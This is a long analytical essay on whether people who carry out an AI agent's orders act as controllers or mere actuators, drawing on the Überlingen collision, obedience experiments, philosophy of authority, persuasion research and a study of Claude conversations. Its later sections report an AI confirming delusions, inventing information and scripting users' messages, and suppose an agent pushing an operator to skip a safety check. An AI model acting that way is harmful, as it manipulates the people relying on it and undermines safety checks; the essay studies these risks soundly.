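Leveson and Thomas warn that a control structure "does not assume obedience". An arrow from air traffic control to a flight crew means only that air traffic control can send the crew instructions. They also allow for a part of a system that both controls and is controlled, such as an aircraft's automation, which controls the physical systems below it and takes commands from the crew above. An operator who takes orders from an agent can therefore still be the controller of valve 3, as long as the operator still decides something.

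The agent's order belongs on the list of unsafe control actions whether the operator is a controller or an actuator, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to leave one out just because a safeguard exists. How the operator is classified determines whether they count as a safeguard and whose beliefs matter. Belief-based classification looks for a flaw in the recipient's process model, but an actuator has no process model, so the analyst has to examine the agent's instead. The agent may wrongly register the tank as empty. If it registers the level correctly and gives the order to meet a production target, there may be no mistaken belief anywhere.

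### Thirty-five seconds to avoid a collision

Aviation has for decades used a machine that people are supposed to obey at once, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how long remains until the closest approach. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the alert thresholds for flight above about 20,000 feet. With 48 seconds left, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and start looking for the other aircraft. With 35 seconds left, they hear a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and a dial shows the rate they must reach, typically 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

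Pilots train to follow these advisories immediately, partly because there is so little time. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) gives them five seconds to respond, after which they should accelerate upwards or downwards at a quarter of the strength of gravity. For an aircraft in level flight, the height gained by the closest approach is

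h = v(T − r − v/2a)

where *v* is the required rate (25 feet per second), *T* is the time available (35 seconds), *r* is the reaction time and *a* is the acceleration (about 8 feet per second squared). A crew that reacts in 5 seconds gains about 710 feet. One that talks it over and reacts in 15 seconds gains about 460 feet, since every second of thought costs 25 feet.

Pilots also lack some of the information they need to decide for themselves. They cannot hear the advisory in the other cockpit. The aircraft they can see may not be the one that set off the alarm, so a crew could reason sensibly from what they see and still turn towards the danger.

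Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts air traffic control. BAZL's *Resolution advisories* (2025) restates this rule for Switzerland. But even under the rules, pilots are not quite actuators, because IATA and EUROCONTROL make an exception where following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, and give priority to warnings about a stall, wind shear or proximity to the ground.

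### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with a crew of two were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was handling both. A colleague was resting, which the company had tolerated for years on quiet nights. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and radio recordings.

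| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Air traffic controller starts to order a descent | |
| 36 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Crew begins to descend |
| 29 | Air traffic controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
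| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the first advisory to climb, the copilot, who sat behind the pilots and had no official function on this flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was "climb". The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the air traffic controller.

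Treating this crew as an actuator works surprisingly well. Leveson and Thomas list conflicting commands from other controllers and an incorrect priority scheme among the reasons an actuator may respond wrongly. In 2002 the priority was unclear. International guidance left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide required them to follow an advisory except in an emergency, but it also described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. In the Tupolev's flight manual, the most important means of avoiding a collision were looking out and correctly executing air traffic control's instructions. BFU counted these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes. A single fixed priority would repair them, and writing one doesn't require a theory of what the crew believed.

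An analyst who treats the crew as a controller finds several flaws in people's process models. The crew did not know that the Boeing had an advisory to descend. The air traffic controller did not know about the Tupolev's advisory, because the automatic link that could have sent it to the ground was not yet in use. The air traffic controller also told the crew that there was traffic to their right, when the Boeing was on their left.

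If somebody had told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was descending too, they would almost certainly have climbed, so by the correction test, better information would have been an effective safeguard. But it would have had to reach them within about half a minute, while they were already listening to two sets of instructions. The false report about the Boeing's position cannot explain why they started to descend, because it came after they had started. They also kept descending after the flight navigator said that the Boeing was going to pass beneath them, which was a reason not to descend.

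The Boeing's crew were close to ideal actuators. They responded to the advisory within about two seconds and reached the required rate of descent twelve seconds after switching off the autopilot. They still died, because their advisory was safe only if the Tupolev's crew did not do the opposite of what their own advisory instructed. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided. If the Tupolev's crew had ignored both orders they received and stayed level, the Boeing would probably have passed safely below. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators concluded that the only procedure TCAS allows after an advisory is to follow it.

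### How often pilots comply

Twenty years later, compliance was still far from automatic. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to assess 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The stricter of their two methods tests whether the aircraft had reached the required rate, and the other allows for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change course.

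| Share of advisories followed | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Method with allowances | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Method with allowances, adding weak responses in the right direction | 86.4% | 82.1% |

Compliance with advisories to climb or descend never exceeded 33% by either method. With allowances, about 40% of responses to them were in the right direction but too weak, and only around 5% were in the opposite direction. A weak response looks more like poor execution than a decision to disobey, so the actuator model may describe it better. An opposite response is harder to explain without considering what the pilot was thinking, and the study did not investigate reasons.

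Some pilots may have had good reason for doubt. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an earlier account of the research, reports that two-thirds of advisories were instructions to level off. These often occur when one aircraft is climbing and another descending quickly towards levels 1,000 feet apart, and air traffic control has separated them correctly. A pilot who expects to level off anyway may see no emergency, and will usually be right.

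In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), airline pilots flew a simulated arrival into Dallas-Fort Worth and were told to use their best judgement about traffic. They complied fully in 68% of runs, though on average they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. A training programme improved compliance, but changing the traffic display made no significant difference. This is some evidence that pilots do not disobey only because they lack information, although a different display might have worked better, and training can also change what pilots believe about TCAS.

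Manufacturers can also replace the human actuator with a mechanical one. On aircraft with an Airbus function that helps crews fly an advisory, the autopilot can perform the manoeuvre. The pilots must then supervise the autopilot and take over if it does not hold the commanded rate, so they need a process model again. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiments, automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the time in compliance for one difficult advisory, which requires climbing through the other aircraft's altitude.

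### A dose above the label

Nurses in a famous experiment had several minutes to respond to an instruction and could read the relevant fact on a box, whereas pilots have seconds and cannot see what the machine's advice depends on. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unfamiliar "Dr Smith" telephone nurses on duty in hospital wards and order 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten for a patient. The label gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams. Hospital rules did not allow such orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. The capsules contained a harmless sugar.

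Twenty-one of the 22 nurses were on their way to give the dose when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses, 10 of 12 said they would not have given it, as did all 21 student nurses. People are evidently poor at predicting their own obedience, so asking operators whether they would check an instruction is not a reliable way to decide whether to model them as controllers or actuators.

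About half of the nurses said afterwards that they had noticed the discrepancy in the dose. They had the true information and obeyed anyway. However, a nurse could know what the label said and still believe, wrongly in this case, that the doctor had a good reason to exceed the printed maximum. The experiment shows that a correct label may not stop an act, so adding another label is a doubtful remedy. It does not show that the nurses would have gone ahead if they had believed that the patient would come to harm.

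Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson found far less obedience in 1977. Only 2 of 18 nurses were prepared to give an overdose of Valium. These nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues, and the caller gave the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff.

The samples are too small to give precise rates, but chance cannot plausibly explain a difference between 21 in 22 and 2 in 18. The experiments were eleven years apart and differed in several ways, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Familiarity with the drug probably mattered, which favours belief as an explanation, because someone who has handled Valium for years knows what too much of it does. But being able to ask a colleague may have given nurses the confidence to refuse as well as information. Nurses behaved much like actuators in one experiment and like controllers in the other, so we cannot choose between the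 two models by job title alone.

### What makes something an order

According to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, someone who gives an order, unlike someone who offers persuasive advice, intends the hearer to treat it as a reason to act that replaces the hearer's own deliberation about whether to do so. On this view, the speaker also intends the order to be a reason whatever its content, so an officer could have ordered the opposite and expected the same obedience.

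Joseph Raz developed this into an account of authority. An authoritative order replaces some of the other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. In Raz's example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who considers the arguments and decides. If they then weigh the decision against those same arguments, they count the arguments twice and defeat the purpose of having an arbitrator.

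The earlier figures for valve 3 illustrate the difference. The expected harm was 5 from waiting and 20 from opening the valve. Suppose an operator counts disobeying the agent as a further harm of 10 and weighs it with the other reasons. Waiting now totals 15 and opening still totals 20, so the operator keeps the valve shut. A second operator, who lets the order replace the weighing, opens the valve without comparing anything. Raising the expected harm of opening from 20 to 200 would give the first operator a stronger reason to keep the valve shut, but it would not affect the second, who isn't using the number.

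Raz thinks people should accept such a replacement only under certain conditions. An authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its orders than by judging for themselves. TCAS plausibly meets that condition during a resolution advisory. An agent that schedules transfers might meet it when choosing the order in which to fill tanks, but not when judging whether a particular valve is safe to open.

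In the arbitrator example, the parties can stop weighing the arguments because the arbitrator has already weighed them. But if the agent never reads the gauge on tank B because it treats the level as the operator's responsibility, and the operator doesn't read it because the agent gave an order, then nobody has considered the level. The flaw is in how they have divided the work, since each might be right that the other is normally careful.

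### When a report works as an order

Wording is a poor guide to whether a message is an order. The philosopher David Lewis showed why with signalling games, in which a sender observes a situation and sends a signal to a receiver, who acts on it. Suppose the agent shows a red light when tank B is full and a green light when it has room. The operator keeps valve 3 shut on red and opens it on green. Red could mean "the tank is full" or "keep the valve shut", and both meanings fit this pattern of behaviour equally well.

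Lewis distinguishes reports from orders by who is free to deliberate. The light is a report if the agent always matches it to the level and the operator decides how to respond, and an order if the agent decides which colour to show and the operator always responds to each colour in the same way. Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman later used games of this kind to study how orders and reports could come to differ without a language to define them.

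The difference appears when something unusual happens. Suppose tank B has room, but a repair crew is working below it and opening the valve would endanger them.

| Who deliberates | What the light is | Who needs to know about the crew |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | A report | The operator, who can keep the valve shut on green |
| The agent | An order | The agent, which has to show red although the tank has room |
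| Both | Partly a report and partly an order | Both, as well as who has the final say |
| Neither | Neither | Whoever designed the rule |

This is almost the same as the choice between a controller and an actuator. It also means that the first valve message, "Tank B is empty", could work as an order. An operator who has heard it hundreds of times, and always opened the valve next, may respond to it as they would to a green light. Belief-based classification would still put the message under false beliefs about the state of the process. The safeguard for that class is an independent gauge, which would help only if the operator started deliberating again.

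### Working for an AI agent

People already carry out the decisions of AI agents. In Project Vend, an experiment that Anthropic and Andon Labs described in 2025, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock and set the prices, and Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves at its request. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss. The staff were there to do the physical work, not to correct the prices, so an analyst studying the losses could reasonably treat the staff as actuators and look at how Claude made its decisions.

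People outside the chain of command were sometimes the better safeguard. In a later phase of the project, the AI agents favoured a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until an employee with no orders to follow pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

Hired strangers may be in a weaker position than either group. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands. This shows that agents can give paid instructions, but not that workers carry them out unchecked. When an agent divides a task between several workers, it can leave each without the information needed to object. If one worker removes a lock from valve 3 and another opens the valve an hour later, each may have followed an instruction that looked harmless. An analyst who treats the workers as controllers will look for a mistake in their decisions, even though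 neither made one.

The evidence on whether people check what an AI proposes is stronger for office work. Some Claude users have sent messages that Claude scripted for them word for word, and most of the paid testers in Anthropic's permission experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. But the agent would have executed that command for them, and someone who must turn a valve by hand may be more careful. Still, a plant that relies on its operator to catch bad orders should have better evidence that the operator will catch them than a job description that requires it.

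### Four things to check

Whether to model someone as a controller depends on the particular order and the conditions in which it arrives. Four conditions matter most.

The person needs enough time to notice a problem, judge it and act. Five minutes is plenty for reading a gauge, but a pilot who pauses to think about a TCAS instruction can lose the height that the manoeuvre was supposed to gain.

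The person must have a source of information, other than the agent that gave the order, that would show if the order was wrong. An operator with a separate gauge has one, but a pilot who cannot hear the other cockpit's advisory often does not.

A written rule should say that the person may refuse the AI system's instructions, and they should not lose their bonus or job for doing so. The rules supported Hofling's nurses in refusing, but most still complied, so written authority is not enough. Whether people refuse also depends on what they expect to happen to them afterwards.

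People who have followed many correct orders may have had little practice in refusing one. Pilots also get little practice with resolution advisories in flight, since Drozdowski and Michalski found only about one for every 6,567 flight hours. The captain of the Boeing in the Überlingen collision had flown 851 hours in the previous year, and at that rate would meet an advisory roughly once every eight years. Training therefore has to supply most of the experience, but *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots practised advisories to climb or descend through another aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time. The Tupolev's crew had received TCAS training but had never taken part in line-oriented simulator training, in which crews rehearse problems as part of a realistic flight.

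If any of the four is clearly missing, the cautious choice is to model the person as an actuator when asking whether they would stop a bad order. Otherwise the analysis assumes the plant has a check that may never happen. When asking whether they might disobey a good order, it is more cautious to model them as a controller, because people who lack the means to refuse well can still refuse a good order. Using both models takes more work, but it avoids assuming whichever kind of person is convenient for each question.

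The missing condition also suggests what to change. An operator who lacks information needs a gauge. An operator who has the information but no authority needs a rule and a supervisor who will enforce it. If the operator has no time to act, the plant needs an interlock, because better information would arrive too late to help.

### An actuator that can say no

Many jobs fall between the two models. A pilot should normally follow an advisory without weighing it, but should refuse if the aircraft is about to stall. The operator could work the same way, opening valves on the agent's order except when the gauge shows a full tank or someone is working below.

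Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and great ones explains how such a person can check an order without making the whole decision again. If someone adds a long column of whole numbers and one fraction and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. Another total might be wrong by thousands, but nobody would find the error without repeating the sum. A person who mostly follows orders can reasonably look for clear mistakes. Great mistakes that are not clear have to be caught elsewhere, such as inside the agent or by a second planner.

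The plant should therefore have rules that make dangerous orders clearly wrong. "Do not open valve 3 if tank B reads above 90%" is easy to apply, whereas "Do not open valve 3 if doing so would be unsafe" makes the operator weigh everything again, which following orders was supposed to avoid.

An analyst can model this person both as an actuator that carries out orders and as a controller whose only control action is to refuse them. The four types of unsafe control action then apply to the refusal.

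| Type | The refusal |
|---|---|
| Not given | The operator opens valve 3 although tank B is full |
| Given when unsafe | The operator refuses an order to open an emergency drain |
| Wrong time | The operator objects after opening the valve |
| Wrong duration | The operator keeps refusing after the danger has passed, and another tank overfills |

Refusing an instruction can be the dangerous choice, as it was when the Tupolev's crew in effect refused the advisory to climb. The second and fourth rows are easy to forget if one assumes that refusal is always cautious.

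Noticing a problem and refusing are separate steps. If *n* is the chance that the operator notices a bad order is wrong, and *f* is the chance that they refuse once they have noticed, the chance that they carry it out is

1 − nf

Suppose *n* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.1. The operator then carries out 95% of bad orders, which is about the level of obedience that Hofling found. A better gauge that raises *n* to 1 reduces this only to 90%. Raising *f* to 0.9 without changing the gauge reduces it to 55%, and doing both reduces it to 10%. Belief-based classification leads the analyst towards improving the gauge, which does less on its own than raising *f*.

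Raising *f* probably takes practice as well as permission. If the agent gives ten orders a night and one in a thousand is wrong, the operator will receive a wrong one about once every hundred nights. The plant could add false orders as drills, with the valve isolated so that nobody gets hurt, and thank operators who refuse them. It should also include alarming but correct orders, so that operators don't learn to refuse anything unusual.

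## Can a message change a person's goals or way of deciding but not their beliefs about the facts?

The last of the seven valve messages, "Output comes first tonight, skip the second level check," contains no claim about tank B. An operator who accepts it may keep the same beliefs and still act differently, because a decision also depends on what the person wants and how they decide.

A message could change four things besides a person's beliefs about the facts: the goals they pursue, the weight they give each goal, the options they consider, and the rule that turns their beliefs into an act. France's prompts cover goals and rules separately from beliefs, but they don't show whether a message could change goals or rules without changing beliefs. An example with invented numbers shows how it could. Suppose the operator knows that tank B is full and can deal with the liquid arriving from upstream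 in three ways.

| Option | Output | Expected harm | Output minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open valve 3 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Shut down the upstream unit | 0 | 12 | −12 |
| Send the liquid to tank C | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The operator chooses tank C, which has the best score. Each of the following messages would lead them to open valve 3 instead.

| Target | Message | What changes | New comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
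| Goals | "Let's beat the day shift's record." | Beating the record, which only valve 3 would achieve, is now worth 15 | Valve 3 scores 5, tank C −2 |
| Weights | "Output comes first tonight." | Output counts three times as much | Valve 3 scores 10, tank C 6 |
| Options | "You can open valve 3 or shut the unit down." | The operator doesn't think of tank C | Valve 3 scores −10, shutting down −12 |
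| Decision rule | "Don't weigh it all up, just move as much as you can." | The operator compares only output | Valve 3 scores 10, tank C 4 |

In every row, the operator still correctly expects a harm of 20 from opening valve 3, so repeating the facts about tank B would not stop them. Mentioning tank C would stop the operator who had overlooked it, but only by reminding them of something they already knew. If that operator had taken the message to mean that tank C was out of service, that would be a false belief, which belief-based classification covers.

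Goals and weights overlap, since adopting a goal amounts to raising its weight from zero. Separating them is still useful because people at a plant can rank the goals they have set but may never have thought about rivalry between shifts.

The original message acts on two of the four targets. "Output comes first tonight" changes a weight, and "skip the second level check" changes a rule. An operator who skips the check may keep relying on an old reading, so an analyst could reasonably classify that instruction as working through outdated beliefs. Telling that operator that tank B is full would probably stop them, but it wouldn't stop an operator who has read the gauge and now cares more about output.

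### A forest and three kinds of distortion

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish facts, values and actions, and look for all three in real conversations with an AI model. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values.

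Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In one version, an AI assistant leads the person to think the area is degraded scrubland, when it is a forest with endangered species. In another, the person knows the forest matters ecologically, but the conversation pressures them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. In the third, the person knows the facts and still wants to protect the forest, but is short of time and asks the AI to draft a public comment, which fails to express their position.

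The second version is the clearest case of a message that changes a person's values but not their beliefs about the facts. The third is less clear, because someone who submits a draft without reading it properly has a false belief, or none, about what it says, and would probably withdraw it if told what it said. An analyst who checked only what the person knew about the forest would miss this, because the false or missing belief is about the comment.

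Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations that could not plausibly be relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of conversations, not the conversations themselves. On a validation set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

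They mainly rated the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values. They counted distortion as actual only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as an action based on a false belief or an expression of regret.

| Kind of distortion | A severe case | Severe potential | Actual distortion detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
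| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but they represent roughly 720 conversations with detected distortion of reality and 270 with detected distortion of actions. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, at about 8%, while the rate for software development was below 1%. A conversation about valve schedules is probably more like one about software development than one about a break-up, so the overall rates are a poor guide to what would happen in a plant.

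### Messages sent word for word

The most common form of potential action distortion was complete scripting. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, chose the emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before replying. Users asked what to say, appeared to send the text with little or no change, and came back for the next instruction.

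In about 50 cases, users had sent messages to partners, former partners or relatives that Claude had drafted or coached them through. Many of these users expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These remarks suggest that the users kept their values but changed their decision rule, one of the four targets, by sending what Claude wrote instead of relying on their own judgement.

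But regret can have more than one cause. Many of these messages led to rejection, blocking or a worse conflict. A user who expected a warm reply and got blocked had wrongly predicted how the other person would react, and a better prediction might have stopped them from sending the message. The remark "it wasn't me" fits an inauthentic action better than a bad prediction, but people also disown decisions because they turned out badly.

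Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions that they thought might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. As each condition became more severe, the potential for distortion mostly rose, and so did the share of conversations in which distortion actually happened. Authority and attachment had the strongest associations with actual distortion. Users who treated Claude as an authority most often cast it as an expert or mentor, though some called it "Master" and asked permission for routine decisions.

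This is a correlation, and one part of it may arise partly from the rating method, because a user who says "you know better than me" gives a rater evidence of both authority and delegated judgement. It is still a useful warning for the valve case, since an operator who treats the scheduling agent as a mentor may accept its priorities as well as its readings.

### Why the count for values was zero

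The method detected no cases of value distortion in 1.5 million conversations, so the true rate of detectable cases is probably below about one in 500,000. But it could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whom an AI has persuaded that the economy matters more than the forest will ordinarily think their view has improved, so they have no reason to complain.

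False beliefs are easier to find than changed priorities. If a user says that intelligence agencies are sending coded messages through their router, a rater can judge the claim implausible whether or not the user ever doubts it. The rater can't check "I now think the economy matters more" in the same way, because the transcript seldom records what the user thought before. The higher count for reality may therefore reflect how visible false beliefs are as much as how common they are.

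Feedback data supports this interpretation. Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave conversations with actual reality distortion a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that many didn't notice it. They rated the other two kinds of actual distortion, including distortion of value judgements, well below average. The researchers attribute these low ratings to the fact that such cases were often identified by expressions of regret.

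The study also covered only Claude, and it looked at single conversations, so it could not track a gradual change in someone's priorities over months. In conversations with potential for value distortion, users almost always asked for the moral verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?". Some might have reached the same verdict without an AI, and the study had no comparison group to test this.

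Authenticity is also the wrong standard for a safety analyst, who has to judge an operator's priorities by the hazards they lead to. An operator who has always cared more about output than safety acts authentically by opening valve 3 over a full tank. An agent that pressured this operator into caution would distort their values, in Sharma and colleagues' sense, but would prevent the overflow. The study still offers a good way to separate values from facts.

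### Does an advert inform or appeal?

In *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) review evidence on messages to consumers, voters, donors and investors, and divide economists' explanations of how these messages work into two groups. In belief-based models, a message changes behaviour by changing what people believe. This group includes models in which people reason badly, for example by counting a repeated claim twice or forgetting that a seller wants to make a sale. In preference-based models, a message changes behaviour independently of beliefs. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, for example, treat an advert as something that makes the product more enjoyable.

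DellaVigna and Gentzkow admit that they stretch the term "preference-based" to cover everything that doesn't work through belief. This makes the division complete but less useful to an analyst, because a new goal, a forgotten option and a changed decision rule would all fall into the same group, although they need different remedies.

The two groups of models make different predictions, so researchers can partly tell them apart. If a message works by informing people, it should have less effect on those who are already sure. Suppose an advert multiplies a viewer's odds that a yogurt is good by 4. Someone who thought the chance was 50% moves to 80%, while someone who thought it was 1% moves only to about 4%. Daniel Ackerberg compared households' purchases of a new yogurt, Yoplait 150, with their exposure to television adverts for it. For households that had never bought the yogurt, one more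 advert a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut. For those that had, the effect was a fifth as large and not statistically significant. This fits a belief-based model well, though people who have settled into a routine might also respond less to any appeal.

If a message works by informing people, its effect should also depend on its source. In one study, newspaper endorsements had a large effect on voting intentions only when the paper backed a party it usually opposed. Large investors allowed for analysts' bias by ignoring "buy" recommendations from those whose firms did business with the company, while small investors took the recommendations at face value. Both groups responded through their beliefs, but the small investors' beliefs were less accurate.

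Preference-based models predict that a message can work even when it conveys no information. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues varied the letters that a South African lender sent to 53,194 past clients. Adding a photograph of an attractive woman, which gave no information about the loan, raised the share of clients who applied from 8.5% to 9.1%. That was about the same effect as a large price cut of two percentage points off the monthly interest rate. Still, the photograph changed the decisions of only about 0.7% of the clients who would not otherwise have applied.

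Even here, a belief may have been involved. The photograph may have got people to read a letter they would otherwise have thrown away, in which case the terms of the loan persuaded them. Clients may also have taken a glossy letter as a sign of a sound lender. DellaVigna and Gentzkow acknowledge that attention and framing make the two groups harder to tell apart.

People sometimes avoid fundraisers, which suggests that a request does more than inform them. If it only offered information, they could ignore what they didn't need and would have no reason to avoid it except to save time. DellaVigna and colleagues gave some households a written notice the day before a charity collector visited. This reduced the share of people who were at home by 10% to 25%, and giving fell by 30% when the notice included a "do not disturb" box to tick. Many people had evidently been giving because they found it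 hard to refuse someone at the door.

An analyst could adapt the test of certainty to messages about valve 3. "Tank B is empty" should have almost no effect on operators who have just read a reliable gauge. If "Output comes first tonight" affects them as much as it affects operators who haven't read the gauge, it probably doesn't work through a belief about the level.

The distinction also affects whether more information is a good remedy. In the simplest belief-based model, with one rational listener, persuasion can't make the listener worse off on average, and more sources of information will often help. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that welfare effects are harder to judge if people reason badly or persuasion works through emotion or preferences.

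### Plans that start an action

The clearest evidence of an effect on how people decide comes from research on if-then plans, which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer introduced in 1993 as "implementation intentions". A goal intention specifies a result, such as "I want to eat more fruit", while an implementation intention ties an action to a cue, such as "If I'm looking for a snack, then I'll eat an apple first."

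Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021), in *If-then planning*, describe two steps by which such a plan works. First, people notice the cue more easily and attend to it even when this interferes with what they are doing. Second, the plan links cue and response in memory, so when the cue appears, the response the person chose in advance starts quickly, with little effort and without a new decision.

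People often don't do something even when they want to. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. A plan is meant to narrow that gap, so it was a natural strategy for the AI in the petition study to try.

*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), the largest meta-analysis of if-then plans, combined 642 tests and found average effects of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. The effect on behaviour was 0.27, according to *Implementation Intentions*, The Behavioral Scientist's guide to this research. The average for all outcomes was 0.36, which fell to 0.15 under one correction for publication bias. The effect on behaviour is close to the average effect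 of fear appeals.

Effects varied widely around the average. Plans worked better when people rehearsed them, put them in an if-then form and were already highly motivated. The Behavioral Scientist describes an English study of 114 women, most of them keen to have cervical screening. Of those who wrote down when, where and how they would make an appointment, 92% attended, compared with 69% of the others. Telephone calls that helped American voters plan their trip to the polls raised turnout only from 42.9% to 43.8%, though many never answered.

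Plans that other people supply may be especially relevant to AI agents. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, point out that the 642-test analysis found a larger effect, 0.43, in a subgroup of clear if-then plans. They think this subgroup leaned towards laboratory studies in which researchers gave participants a plan. Their own analysis, which excluded looser kinds of planning and covered everyday eating, found that people with plans reported eating about a quarter of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day. An agent that writes the operator's plan supplies it much as the laboratory researchers did, but the operator's shift is more like everyday life.

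Suppose that at eight o'clock, when tank B has plenty of room, the agent suggests to the operator, "When the pump light turns green, open valve 3." The operator agrees and rehearses the plan. By midnight the tank has filled. The light turns green, and the operator opens the valve without thinking about the level. The agent said nothing false, and the operator could have reported the correct level if asked.

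### Would a plan survive a high cost?

In three experiments reviewed by Bieleke and colleagues, Legrand and colleagues tested whether people stick to a plan once following it becomes unpleasant. A total of 240 students had to match coloured cards as fast as possible. One correct card always appeared early, so choosing it was quickest, but doing so had an unpleasant consequence. The experiments compared students who had only a goal with students who also had an if-then plan. The table shows the share of choices that went to the early card in the first and last quarters of each experiment.

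| Consequence of choosing the early card | Goal only | If-then plan |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of noise | 73.6% to 60.2% | 72.4% to 70.0% |
| Repeated key presses | 73.4% to 63.4% | 73.8% to 76.6% |
| A loss of money | 59.9% to 39.0% | 72.1% to 30.5% |

People kept following a plan when the consequences were mild, but abandoned it when they lost money. This suggests that an operator who has the full tank in mind would abandon the plan too, since an injury is far worse than anything in these experiments. However, the students learned about the consequences by experiencing them many times. An operator may open valve 3 over a full tank only once, and the plan could trigger the action before they consider the consequences.

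A warning at midnight might well interrupt the operator, so the correction test wouldn't show that the plan was the problem. A better remedy is to change the plan to "If the light is green and tank B reads below 90%, then open valve 3." The plant could also bar agents from suggesting any valve plan that leaves out the tank level.

### Is a value judgement a belief?

A defender of belief-based classification can object that value judgements are themselves beliefs. On this view, an operator who accepts "Output comes first tonight" comes to believe, falsely, that output matters more than safety. Philosophers call this view cognitivism, which is separate from the theory of emotion with the same name. Much ordinary talk supports it, since people argue about what matters, give reasons, and sometimes admit that they were wrong.

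Judgements of fact and value are also hard to separate in practice. Sharma and colleagues treat someone's height as a matter of reality and their moral character as a matter of value, but accept that judgements of character can fall under either. If an AI tells a user that their partner is "manipulative", it both describes what the partner does and condemns it. A user who accepts the description may form a false belief about the partner as well as a new attitude towards them.

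The usual answer comes from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Beliefs represent how things are, but people act only because they also want something. Many philosophers explain the difference with a later example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list doesn't match his basket, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the detective's list, because it should fit the world, while a desire is like the shopper's, because the person tries to make the world fit it.

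On the Humean view, two operators can agree about every fact and still choose differently because they want different things, and neither has to be mistaken. The message about output changes what the operator wants, and saying that the operator now "believes output comes first" just describes that change in other words.

Critics of Hume reply that some beliefs motivate people by themselves. An operator who judges that they must warn the crew below tank B may not also need a desire to warn them. Humeans can point to an exhausted operator who sincerely judges that they ought to do the second level check but doesn't do it. The critics will answer that this operator is irrational, and that the judgement would normally have been enough to motivate them. Philosophers still disagree about this, and an experiment on valves wouldn't settle it.

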